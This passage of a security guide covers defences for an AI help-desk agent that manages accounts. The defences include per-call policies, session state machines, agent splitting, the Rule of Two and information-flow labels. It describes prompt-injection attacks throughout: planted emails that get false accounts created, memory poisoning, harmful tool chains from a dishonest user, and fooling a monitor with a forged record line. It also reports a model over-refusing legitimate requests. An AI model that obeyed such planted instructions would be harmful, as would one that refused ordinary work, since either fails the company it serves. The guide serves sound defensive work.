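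The Hacker News (2026) confirmed the flaw in the then-current version. In May, Anthropic had restricted outside software to the fixed tasks after an earlier flaw let it submit any instruction. In the default mode, a forged click still opened an approval box that the user had to answer, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran without one. Anthropic had not released a patch by 14 July.

The approval box therefore still helped, but only for users who had kept it on. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, and an agent can check this before starting a task. For something as serious as an administrator role, the help desk should ask for approval outside the browser page and the agent's conversation, for example on the directory's own sign-in page with a second factor.

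### Creating an account in two steps

The directory can also separate creating an account from making it usable. `create_user` then produces a disabled account with no password or sign-in link. The directory looks up the hiring manager in the personnel system and sends that manager a message. The manager signs in to the directory, checks the details and activates the account, and the directory sends the new employee the link only after that. The agent's credential doesn't permit it to activate accounts, and the technician who requested this one can't activate it either.

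This adds a short wait for the honest contractor and one decision for her manager, who is the person most likely to know whether the company hired her. If the false request got past the policy, perhaps because someone had disabled the personnel check during an outage, there would be no manager to confirm the hire. The account would stay disabled, and the directory could delete it after a week.

The separation works only if nothing else can enable the account. A general tool for updating users could enable it, as could a password reset that automatically reactivates accounts. The directory must therefore refuse password resets, like the one in the BodySnatcher demonstration, until the manager activates the account. It should also withhold roles until then, or at least show them to the manager, who might otherwise recognise the name and unknowingly activate an administrator account.

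Most managers would activate only a few accounts a year, far fewer than the prompts a coding agent's user answers in a day, so they are less likely to become careless. They can also check each name against their memory of whom they hired. A manager who hires 80 seasonal workers in one week has less protection. Activation also doesn't protect existing accounts, so `assign_role` still needs its own limits.

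### Identical calls with different histories

A policy that examines a single call bases its decision on the caller, the tool, the arguments and any records it looks up, so two calls that match on all of these get the same decision. AWS presents this predictability as an advantage of Cedar. The personnel record is enough to tell the false contractor from the honest one.

Suppose a sales employee is entitled to a standard role that lets her edit the shared price list, but doesn't have it yet. If her manager asks a technician to arrange it, the agent calls `assign_role` for the technician. If an attacker takes over her account and emails the help desk to ask for the role, the agent makes the same call for the same technician. The policy allows the call in both cases because her personnel entry includes the role, and in the second case the attacker can then change the company's prices.

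Blocking the call would also block her manager's request. Still, the policy and the two-step creation together stop or limit most of the attacks described so far:

| Attack on the help desk | Result |
|---|---|
| A stranger requests an account for a contractor nobody hired | Refused, because there is no personnel entry |
| A stranger uses a real contractor's name with another address | Refused, because the address doesn't match |
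| A contractor with an ordinary account asks for an administrator role | Refused, because the role is privileged |
| A planted attachment changes the role listed for a job | Refused, unless the person's entry already includes that role |
| A hijacked agent tries to create many accounts | Limited to approved people without accounts, and to ten a day |
| Someone steals the credential for creating accounts | Can create disabled accounts until it expires, but cannot activate them or assign roles |
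| A stranger with an employee's account requests a standard role she is due | Allowed |
| A planted instruction puts confidential data in a file for an approved recipient | Allowed |

The last two attacks succeed because nothing is wrong with the call itself. To stop them, the software would need a record of the earlier calls, or of who supplied the request and the file's contents.

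## Limiting sequences of calls

A sequence rule permits or refuses a call based on the calls before it. The simplest kind is a forbidden pair, such as "no `create_user` after `read_mail`". "After" has to mean at any later point in the session. If it covered only the next call, the agent could search for a file in between and the rule would no longer apply.

A list of forbidden pairs soon gets long. Four of the help desk's tools can return an outsider's text and the other four can act as sinks, which makes 16 pairs, and every new tool adds more. A list of pairs also can't cover a danger that takes three calls. Answering a stranger's email is ordinary help-desk work, and so is sending a supplier a document at a technician's request. The risk comes when the agent reads a stranger's email, opens a company document and then sends email outside the company.

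Some rules require an earlier call instead of forbidding a later one. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a rule that lets an agent change a resource only after reading it, and another that allows a change at most once, even if the agent retries after an unclear response. At the help desk, the second rule would prevent a retry from creating two accounts for one person. *Sapien* uses stricter policies that list the permitted sequences. A call can run only if the session's earlier calls, followed by the new one, match the start of a listed sequence.

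### A state machine for the help desk

Software can replace the list of pairs with a few facts about each session, which it updates after every call and checks before the next one. Three yes-or-no facts are enough for the help desk:

Each session starts with three flags set to `no`. `outside` records whether the agent has read text an outsider may have written, `private` whether it has read company data, and `changed` whether it has changed an account.

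BEFORE A CALL
  create_user, assign_role
    refuse if outside = yes
  send_mail to an address outside the company
    refuse if outside = yes and (private = yes or changed = yes)

AFTER A CALL, EVEN IF IT FAILED
  read_mail, search_web       outside = yes
  search_files, read_file     private = yes
                              outside = yes if a file came from outside
  create_user, assign_role    changed = yes
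```

Failed calls count because an error message can contain an outsider's text, and a `create_user` call that times out may still have created the account. Once a fact becomes "yes", it stays "yes" for the rest of the session, so the set of permitted calls can only shrink. The third fact matters when the agent creates an account before reading mail, because an attacker could then use a planted email to request the account's details.

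The software doesn't have to interpret the conversation to apply these rules. *ActGov* similarly reduces an agent's history to a small, fixed set of records before checking a call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) reports that Amazon recently added support for policies about the order of events, under the name Dogwood.

The state machine distinguishes two requests that a per-tool policy could not. When the sales employee's manager asked a technician to assign her role, the technician typed the request and the agent read no mail in that session. When an attacker asked from her stolen account, the request arrived through `read_mail`, so the state machine would block `assign_role`. It would also block the same request if an honest employee emailed it.

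### What a monitor can enforce

The theory comes from *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), which described monitors of this kind as security automata. The paper's first example is a two-state automaton that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. It starts in a "no file read" state and moves to the second state when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message.

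Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are policies requiring that some bad thing never happen. A violation must be visible after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Rules about an agent's earlier calls can meet this condition, as Basin (2012) notes for history-based access control.

A monitor cannot guarantee that something good eventually happens. In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor can stop an online seller from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but it can't make the seller serve the customer. Similarly, no sequence rule can ensure that the honest contractor gets her account.

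Monitors also can't enforce an exact ban on information flow, which is a more serious limit here. Whether an email influenced a new account depends on what the agent would have done with a different email, and a monitor observes only what the agent did. Schneider notes that a monitor can instead enforce a stricter policy that rules out the influence along with some harmless runs. The help desk's rule does this by refusing the account whenever an outsider's text might have influenced the call, even if it made no difference.

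A monitor also has to cover every route to the forbidden action. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden. If the help desk shares a folder with customers, saving a document there sends it to them, so the rule for `send_mail` must also cover `write_file` in that folder. The program must also be unable to change the monitor's state, so the three facts belong in the gateway between the agent and its tools, where no tool can overwrite them.

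### The cost to honest work

When the false onboarding request arrives, `read_mail` sets `outside` to "yes". The agent can still find and open the procedure, but the software blocks `create_user`, so the stranger gets no account. The honest contractor's email leads to the same calls, so the software blocks her account too. A technician can create it by starting a new session and typing in her details, but this is safe only if the details come from the personnel system and not from the email.

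In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often history rules would interrupt honest work. They replayed recorded runs through a monitor with five rules, which required earlier approval for deletions, payments, outgoing messages, changes to devices and the removal of protections. On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of the 123 honest runs. On banking tasks, at least one fired in 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of honest runs.

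The false alarms are partly due to AgentDojo's design. Its users give one instruction and say nothing more, so no approval can appear in the record and the rules flag every risky action. In another benchmark, τ-bench, the user and agent converse, and 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything. The same rules would probably interrupt legitimate work less often there, but τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

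A more specific rule flagged only payments to people who hadn't appeared in the account records earlier in the run. It reduced the share of honest banking runs flagged from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. However, an attacker can write part of the history that this rule depends on. When the researchers planted one line that resembled an account record, the rule accepted 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this weakness, without changing detection or false alarms, by accepting a payee only if the name appeared in the reply to a lookup the agent had made. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still deceive the monitor.

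### Splitting the agent in two

The help desk can let honest requests through by dividing the work between two agents. The first has `read_mail` and a tool for submitting a form, but no administrative tools. The second has `create_user` and `assign_role`, but never receives the email. Ordinary software checks the form in between:

| Field | What the software accepts |
|---|---|
| Kind of request | One option from a fixed list |
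| Name and contact address | A pair that matches one approved entry in the personnel system |
| Job | The job in that entry |
| Start date | The date in that entry |
| Original message | An identifier that the software adds itself |

The software then passes on the personnel system's values instead of the first agent's text. The second agent can start with `outside` set to "no" because of this comparison, and putting the email's words into a form would not be enough.

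The false contractor has no personnel entry, so the software rejects the form and the second agent never starts. The honest contractor's form matches hers, so the second agent creates her account, subject to a further check by the `create_user` policy.

The company should assume that an attacker can make the first agent submit any form. If the software checked only the format, the false contractor's name and address would pass, and the second agent would create the account. Splitting the work between two agents keeps an outsider's instructions away from the administrative tools, but the personnel check is needed to catch false information. An attacker could also name a real contractor whose account is due, choose the wrong kind of request, or submit hundreds of forms.

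If the first agent handles the whole mailbox in one session, one email can also affect how it handles the others. For example, the email could make the agent change the address on the honest contractor's form so that her request fails. Starting a new session for each message prevents this. The first agent also shouldn't supply the identifier of the original message. *Trident* (2026) also has a separate model for reading data, and does not accept that model's statement about a value's source as evidence.

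A field for comments would undo much of the protection, because it could carry the email's instructions to the second agent. Even a name field can hold a sentence, which is another reason to send the second agent the personnel system's copy of the name. But a form this strict leaves the second agent so little to decide that an ordinary script could create the account instead. The company needs a second agent mainly for requests that vary, and those require looser forms, which give an attacker more room to insert instructions.

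### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A popular rule of thumb, from Willison's (2025) *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending the data out. The remedy is to remove one of them, and external communication is usually the easiest to restrict. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts it by limiting outbound network requests (Willison, 2026), but planted instructions can still affect ChatGPT's answers.

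The trifecta covers only data theft. A help-desk agent that can create accounts but cannot communicate externally lacks one of the three abilities, yet a stranger's email could still lead it to create an account.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

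- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must start a new session with an empty context or get approval from a person or another reliable check. Meta also allows a one-way switch during a session. For example, an agent can browse the web first and open internal systems only after it has lost the ability to communicate. The name comes from a 2019 rule for Google's Chromium browser, which Willison (2025) describes in *Chromium Docs*. Under that rule, programmers should not combine untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

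In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule but objected that its diagram labeled agents "safe" if they combined untrustworthy inputs with the ability to change state. Such agents can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule's second property covers access to any sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without that property could change only things that don't matter for security. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

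On Ayzenberg's reading of the Rule of Two, `create_user` has two of the three properties by itself, because the directory is a sensitive system and a new account changes it. A session with that tool therefore may not read outsiders' mail. In effect, the rule forbids pairing administrative tools with tools that read such mail, which also blocks the honest contractor unless someone approves her account. Meta acknowledges that people may approve requests without checking them, and that the rule doesn't protect against excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes.

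Permitted calls can also defeat restrictions on communication when they are combined. Claude's web tool could open only addresses the user had typed, addresses a search had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer through a series of these permitted visits, each of which revealed little. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

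Recent results raise the question of whether such strict rules are still necessary. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 scenarios with planted instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode. An Anthropic employee described this as "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could catch every malicious software package that an agent might run when following a project's instructions.

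Even if all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and these attempts reused 72 scenarios. The test covered coding agents and planted instructions, whereas the help desk's false request may contain only a plausible lie. The company should therefore keep strict rules for administrative tools even if its model resists injection well.

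### State that follows stored data

A session's facts are lost when it ends, but the content it saved remains. If the help-desk agent saves a stranger's attachment, `outside` is "no" again at the start of a later session. Opening the attachment has to set `outside` back to "yes", so `write_file` must mark every file it saves in a session that has read outside text. Database records, the agent's memory and an employee's reply that quotes a stranger need the same mark.

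*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose memories carry no such mark. Planted text in emails, code and product pages entered an agent's memory as if it described the user's preferences. The agent later received a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The attack succeeded in 38.8% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every attempt to make it carry out a planted task during a session. Starting a new session, as the Rule of Two suggests, protects the agent only if the new session doesn't load the old memories.

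The facts must also carry over when one agent calls another. In the ServiceNow attack that began with a support ticket, the agent that read the ticket called a second agent that could change records. If the second agent had inherited `outside = yes`, a sequence rule could have blocked the change. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, warns that other agents can treat a compromised agent's output as authoritative, and that messages that look harmless separately can combine into an attack. It recommends monitoring the agents' work as a whole.

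Such monitoring needs better records than most tests provide. Kekatos and colleagues propose a log with twelve fields for each event, including the time, the session, the source, any approval and the state of the system before and after. Because the log includes the time, a rule could, for example, make approvals expire after 24 hours.

The drawback is that marks accumulate. If a report quotes one customer's attachment, every later session that opens the report inherits the mark. After a few months, the agent may be unable to change accounts in any session that has used the shared drive. The company would need a way to clear marks after a check, or to label individual values instead of whole files and sessions.

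### The dishonest user

These defenses don't stop a user who types the requests personally. Every request can look ordinary, `outside` stays at "no", and the two-agent split treats the user's instructions as trusted. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), an AWS study first posted in September, measured how often agents carry out harmful chains for such a user. In each of its 483 cases, every call except the last is harmless by itself.

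Across eight models, the attacks reached their goal in 91.2% of cases on average, with up to three attempts at the final call. The rate was above 90% for every model except Magistral Small, where it was lower mainly because the model sometimes failed to complete the work. The agents explicitly refused in fewer than 4% of cases.

These figures are close to a worst case. The attacker had full knowledge of the tools, data and starting conditions, and the earlier calls were already complete when each test began. On real tool servers, where the attacker knew only the tools' descriptions, the success rate against GPT-4.1 was 35.5% over 32 tasks. Chaining also explains only part of the success, since a single request for the harmful result worked 72.8% of the time on 390 of the cases, compared with 95.1% for the full chain. A GPT-4.1 model judged the outcomes, and the researchers ran each test only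 once.

Instructions to the agent gave limited protection. One defence was an instruction for GPT-4.1 to weigh harms against benefits over the whole conversation before each call. ToolShield, another defence, adds safety guidelines learned from earlier attacks on the same systems.

| Defence on GPT-4.1 | Attack success at the first attempt | Attack success by the third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
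| Weighing harms and benefits | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| ToolShield | 68.5% | 78.1% |

A company that tested only one attempt would have chosen the defence that did worse by the third attempt. Li and colleagues report that other researchers' monitors did much better against recordings of the same attacks, but recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence. Kekatos and colleagues also used the recordings, and their five rules flagged the last call in 71.8% of the chains. Since the rules mostly reacted to the type of action, honest requests for the same actions would have triggered them too.

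The models in *STAC* are now old. *AgentLAB*, from February 2026, extended its method to newer ones and allowed up to 20 turns for each attack:

| Attack and defence | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool chaining by a dishonest user | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| The same, with a safety reminder | 75.7% | 61.2% | 57.9% |
| The same, with Llama Guard, a filter for harmful requests | 48.6% | 49.0% | 46.7% |
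| A harmful task planted in tool results | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0.0% |

Training against planted instructions had not solved the problem of dishonest users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never carried out a planted task, but it completed almost three quarters of the harmful chains when the user asked for them.

Later models may do better. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (May 2026) reports one set of tests in which malicious user requests succeeded in 29.2% of cases with GPT-5.4, 35.3% with Gemini 3 Pro and about 9% to 10% with Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks differ from *AgentLAB*'s, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that the newer models are better at recognising chains. Caution also led GPT-5.2 to refuse some legitimate requests in these tests, including one to create an account for the user.

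### Checking the combined effect and the user's rights

Suppose an accounts clerk covers for different colleagues in different weeks, so her personnel entry lists two standard roles, one for adding suppliers and one for approving payments. Company rules forbid anyone from holding both at once. She asks for the first role on Monday and the second on Thursday. Each `assign_role` call passes the per-tool policy, and no outside text enters either session. Together, the roles would let her add a false supplier and approve payments to it.

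A longer session history could catch this, but it is simpler for `assign_role` to look up the roles she already has and refuse the forbidden combination. That works however many sessions or agents were involved, and even if an employee assigned the first role by hand. When earlier calls have made a lasting change to a system, the final check should examine that system. The session history is still needed for facts that leave no such trace, like which emails the agent has read.

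The final check should also cover the user's permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, because a valid credential doesn't show which actions someone has authorised. For the employee who asked an update agent to clean up the firewall logs, the check would confirm whether the employee is allowed to delete them.

If every sink has such a check, a dishonest user can't use the agent's authority to make changes. Tools that read data need the same check, or the user could still have the agent open private documents. Users can still misuse rights they really have, as they could without an agent. Li and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm destructive actions, but a dishonest user would agree, so someone else has to confirm them.

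## Checking where each argument came from

Once the agent has read a stranger's email, the session flag `outside` blocks every later `create_user` call, even if a technician typed in all the new employee's details. A provenance check can avoid this by tracking where each value came from and which steps it passed through, a record called the value's provenance. The software then allows the call if the employee's name came from the technician and refuses it if the name came from the email.

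The check has four steps:

1. Label each value where it enters. Everything `read_mail` and `search_web` return is untrusted, and the technician's typed request is trusted.
2. When the agent or a tool makes a new value from old ones, combine their labels.
3. Store the label with any value that goes into a file, database or memory, and restore it when a later call reads the value.
4. Before a sink runs, compare each argument's label with what that argument requires.

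The label depends on how the text arrived, not on its content. An employee's email is untrusted too, because an attacker may have taken over the account or the employee may be quoting a stranger. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prefer this labeling to inspecting text for attacks, because each new detector prompts attackers to look for a way around it.

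### The rule and its origin

T stands for trusted and U for untrusted. T is below U because the order follows the direction in which values may move. A trusted value can go anywhere an untrusted one can, but not the reverse.

```
T < U

label(new value) = the highest label among its inputs

allow tool(a1, ..., an) only if, for every argument i,
  label(ai) <= limit(tool, i)
```

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. If the agent builds a login by combining the name in an email with the company's own mail domain, the login is untrusted. For `create_user`, the name, login and contact address would have a limit of T, while the telephone extension could have a limit of U.

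Each argument needs its own limit because honest tasks often mix sources within one tool call. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager. The page has to determine the body of the message but must not determine the recipient. A single limit for the whole call either blocks this task or lets the page choose where the email goes. In tests where the researchers supplied the correct labels, a system that made one decision per tool completed 8.3% of honest tasks, while one with separate limits for each argument completed all of them, and both blocked every attack.

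The rule dates back to Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), which gave every file or variable a security class, specified which classes information could flow between, and defined an operator for the class of any value computed from two others. Denning showed that under mild assumptions the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class at or above both. Much of the argument rests on consistency. If a program may copy *a* to *b* and then *b* to *c*, forbidding it to copy *a* straight to *c* achieves nothing.

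By the same reasoning, a sequence of operations in Denning's model is secure if each operation is secure by itself. This matters a great deal for tool chains because ordinary checks on single calls don't provide that guarantee, so six acceptable calls can together produce an account nobody authorised. Labels restore the guarantee because each value carries the relevant part of its history to the next check. Denning knew of Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's proof that no general procedure can decide whether access rights will leak, and was looking for restrictions that would make security easy to decide.

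Denning's examples concerned secrecy, such as keeping top-secret information out of unclassified files. Work on agents applies the lattice to trust as well. *SPA* (2026) traces the secrecy version to Bell and LaPadula and the trust version to Biba, who held that less trustworthy data should not influence actions that require more trustworthy inputs. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) uses the labels T and U to keep untrusted information out of an agent's planning. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues present their system FIDES, which attaches labels to messages, arguments, results and stored data.

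A company can use more than two labels. Costa and colleagues also describe a label that lists everyone who could have written a value. Combining two values merges their lists, and the "highest" label then means Denning's lowest class at or above both labels.

### The false account, value by value

Suppose the help desk has no other controls, and only staff can write to the folder that holds the onboarding procedure. The false contractor's request then produces these labels:

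| Call | Values going in | Their label | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | The technician's request | Trusted | None | Name, job and address, all untrusted |
| `search_files` | A query from the technician's request | Trusted | None | The procedure's location, trusted |
| `read_file` | The procedure's location | Trusted | None | Required fields and roles, trusted |
| `create_user` | The name and address from the email | Untrusted | Trusted | Refused |
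| `assign_role` | The account ID and a role | Untrusted | Trusted | Would be refused |
| `send_mail` | The sign-in link and the outside address | Untrusted | Trusted recipient, unless the recipient may read the content | Would be refused |

The chain stops at `create_user`, before any account exists. If that tool's limits had been too loose, the call would have returned an account ID. The directory generates the ID, so no part of it comes from the email. But in Costa and colleagues' system, the label on a tool's result reflects the tool's arguments as well as any data it read. The ID would therefore be untrusted, and `assign_role` would reject it.

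This is the right outcome, because the account that the ID refers to would not exist without the email. A system that searched later arguments for the email's text would find no match and allow the role assignment. Fan and colleagues found that without tracking from one step to the next, the share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80%, while legitimate tasks were unaffected.

The role is harder to classify. The words "server administrator" come from the company's own procedure, which is trusted, but the agent chose that line because of the job in the email, which is untrusted. The role is therefore untrusted too.

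### Endorsing the honest request

The honest contractor's email goes through the same steps and gets the same labels, so the software refuses her account too. The labels show that an outsider supplied her details, but not whether the details are correct. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of agent records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly observe that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

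To let her through, the company needs an endorsement, the kind of check that makes an untrusted value trusted for one purpose. The help desk now asks contractors to include their start date, and ordinary code outside the model compares the details with the personnel system:

```
endorse(name, start_date, address)
  entry = the personnel entry that matches all three
  refuse if there is no such entry, or more than one
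  refuse if any of the matching fields is itself untrusted
  return the entry's name, start date, address and role
    labelled trusted, for create_user and assign_role only
```

The false contractor has no entry, so the values stay untrusted and `create_user` still rejects them. The honest contractor's details match her entry, so the code returns the values from it. `create_user` then returns a trusted account ID, and `assign_role` receives the role her manager approved instead of the one her email implies. Any per-tool policy still applies, so an administrator role may need a person's approval.

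The endorsement should not make the values trusted everywhere. Accepting an address for opening this contractor's account should not also approve it for receiving the company's payroll. Fan and colleagues represent an endorsement as a certificate that names the check, the failed requirement it satisfies and the kinds of argument it covers. The value's original sources stay on record. Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit operation in the agent's program, so a reviewer can find every place where an untrusted value becomes trusted.

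Some systems can also accept an untrusted value because it carries little information. In Costa and colleagues' design, a label can include the value's type, and a policy may accept a yes-or-no answer extracted from an email where it would refuse free text. A choice among eight categories gives an outsider at most three bits of influence, which is harmless if the category only becomes the subject line of a reply. At the help desk, however, the answer to "does this person need administrator rights?" is a single bit, and an attacker who controls it could gain those rights.

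A person can endorse data too. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe an agent that finds ten tasks in an email. The user can endorse the email once and let the agent carry out all ten, instead of approving each action separately. This works when the user can judge the whole message. A technician who endorsed the morning's onboarding mail would mark both the false request and the honest one as trusted without having checked either.

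### When the attacker can write to the record

If the company kept its approvals in a spreadsheet on the shared drive, a stranger could send one email that got the agent to add a row and a second that requested the account. Endorsement code that ignored the row's label would then mark the name, start date and address as trusted, and `create_user` would run. An investigator would later find an account with a matching company record, which looks more convincing than an account created without a check.

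Stored labels prevent this version of the attack. The first session wrote untrusted values, so the row is labeled untrusted and the endorsement code rejects it. The protection fails if the row arrives by a route the software doesn't track. For example, a personnel system may let new employees enter their own contact address through a web form. If an attacker can get into that form, the address is unreliable and the manager has to confirm it separately. The company should check who can write to each field it uses for endorsement, since a manager may control the name while the new employee controls the address.

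An attacker may also try to make a value look established by getting it to appear in several places. For example, the agent might save an address from outside text in a contact list and find it there an hour later. Under a rule in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), an address that first appeared in an action proposed by outside text does not become acceptable just because the agent finds it again in the task's history. It can become acceptable if the user's own request independently supports it.

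### Labels on files and readers

In a company with many shared files, the "untrusted" label can spread to almost everything. Finer labels slow this down. Costa and colleagues allow a separate label for each field of a tool's result, so an untrusted customer comment in one field doesn't make the order number in another untrusted.

Files are harder to track when the agent can run arbitrary commands, because one command can read and change many files without showing their contents to the model. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a command shell that monitors which files and websites each command uses. The output gets the labels of what the command actually read, not of everything it could have read. The shell stores each label with its file, so the label survives a new conversation and still applies if a program reaches the file by another path. The shell holds back changes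 to files until it has checked them, and it checks network requests before sending them because they can't be taken back.

Labels can also record who may read a value. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a text based on both. This catches attacks that the help desk's per-tool policy allowed, such as copying individual invoice rows into a file for an auditor who should receive only the totals. The auditor may not read the rows, so the software refuses to send the file.

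The totals inherit the label of the rows they come from, so the software blocks them too. Somebody has to release them, which is called declassification and is the counterpart of endorsement for secrets. Kolluri and colleagues left general declassification out of their agent because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation. Instead, they ask a person to approve the individual message.

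Reader labels also let the help desk answer its mail. The address of a stranger with a printer question is untrusted, so a rule that allowed only trusted recipients would block every reply. Kolluri and colleagues allow a message if the decision and the recipient are both trusted, or if every recipient may read the content. The help desk can therefore send the stranger public printer instructions, but not a sign-in link for somebody else's account.

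### Calls with only trusted arguments

Suppose the company adds a ninth tool, `reset_password`, which takes an account name. A technician types an employee's account name and asks the agent to summarise the messages about that employee's broken laptop. One of the messages comes from an outsider and instructs the agent to reset the account's password first. The agent calls `reset_password` with the name the technician typed. The only argument is trusted, so the call passes the check, and the employee can no longer sign in.

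Here the email influenced the decision to make the call but supplied none of the argument values, so argument labels don't record its influence. Fan and colleagues state that their system does not cover attacks in which the model calls a dangerous tool with trusted values. *Ghost in the Agent* lists this kind of influence as one of the main reasons ordinary tracking fails on agents.

Denning had already described the problem in conventional programs. If *b* starts out nonzero and the program runs "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0", anyone who sees *b* afterwards knows whether *a* was zero, although the program never copied *a*. Denning called this an implicit flow. Denning also describes a solution by Fenton in which the program's current position has a label too. The label rises to cover the condition when the program enters a branch, and drops again when the program leaves. Each assignment inside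 the branch must pass a check that includes this label.

Kolluri and colleagues apply the same idea to agents by labelling the decision to call a tool:

```
allow tool(a1, ..., an) only if
  label(decision to call) <= limit(tool)
  and, for every argument i,
    label(ai) <= limit(tool, i)
```

The decision gets the highest label of anything the model had read when it chose the call. In the laptop example, the model had read an outsider's message, so the decision is untrusted and `reset_password` rejects the call.

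The drawback is that a conversation has no point where a branch ends. Once the model has read the email, every later decision is untrusted, and the help desk is back to something like the `outside` flag. Garby and colleagues restore such a point by letting the agent fork its conversation. A temporary copy reads the email and returns a labelled value, and the program then discards the copy. The main conversation never contains the email, so its later decisions can stay trusted as long as they don't depend on that value.

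The other remedy is for the agent to turn the technician's request into a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any outside content. Messages cannot add to the list, and a list for summarising them would not include `reset_password`. Several of these systems build on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which uses one model to plan without reading untrusted text and another to read that text without being able to call tools.

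A fixed plan determines which calls run but doesn't check whether their contents are true. If the plan is to read each onboarding request and create an account for the person named in it, the false contractor will still get an account. The help desk therefore needs argument labels to stop the false contractor, and either a fixed plan or a labelled decision to stop the password reset.

Not every task allows a fixed plan. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same calls complete it whatever the data is. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, but completing the tasks on a to-do list is not, because the agent has to read the list to know which tools it needs. Onboarding is in between. A plan written as a short program can repeat the same steps for every request, but it has no steps for a contractor who writes that she already has an account and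 needs it moved to another department.

For such tasks, *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes limiting what outside content may add. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result can supply the file's identifier but cannot add a second recipient. The system derives the permitted operations and their scope from the user's request and checks later calls against them. This is more flexible than a fixed plan, but it depends on a model interpreting the request correctly, and the paper counts any call the model wrongly allows as a failure of the defence.

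Planted text can also prevent a call. A message might persuade the agent not to assign a role that a new employee needs. Labelling decisions doesn't help, because no call reaches the check. A fixed plan would make the call anyway. Programs that agents write have a similar problem. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, another system that tracks labels, updated a variable's label only on the branch that ran. A skipped assignment could therefore reveal a secret through a variable still labelled public.

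### Following a value through the model

The rule depends on the software tracking which inputs went into each new value. In conventional code, it can do this by following every copy and calculation. But a language model processes all its input together and generates new text, and nothing in that text identifies which parts of the input it came from.

Rewording makes it harder to track where text came from. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) describes a confidential note about fixing a bug in "Project Titan". One model rewrites it as a fix in the "flagship project", then another reduces it to "Improved login security". A tracker that searched for the project's name would drop the confidentiality label, although the final text still describes the same work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label tracking through language models an open problem. Until someone solves it,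 the paper says, software can only assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs.

Agents use four main methods, each with a typical error:

| Method | How the software labels an argument | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Label the whole context | With the highest label of anything the model has read | Blocks honest calls whose arguments had nothing to do with the outside text |
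| Match values exactly | With the label of the earlier result that contains the same text | Misses reworded values, or matches a value to the wrong source |
| Ask the model for its sources | With the label of whatever source the model names | Accepts a wrong answer from a confused or hijacked model |
| Hide content behind references | With the label stored beside the hidden value | Leaves the agent unable to do tasks that require reading the content |

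Labelling the whole context is the safest method, provided the labels on the inputs are right. *Sightline* (2026) notes that this method never misses a flow but spreads labels to data the output never used, which is called label creep. At the help desk, a name the technician typed would be labelled untrusted as soon as the agent opened the mailbox.

Researchers have tried to reduce the creep by estimating which inputs mattered. *GIF* (2026) makes small changes to the model's internal representation of a passage, measures how much the output shifts, and gives little weight to passages that barely affect it. But *Sightline* warns that an input the model hardly attends to can still decide the output, so any method that ignores weak influences may miss an input that mattered and should report how often this happens.

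Costa and colleagues mention a safer variant by Siddiqui and colleagues, in which software identifies the messages that influenced a response, discards the rest and has the model write the response again. The discarded messages cannot affect the new wording, but they might have affected which messages the software kept.

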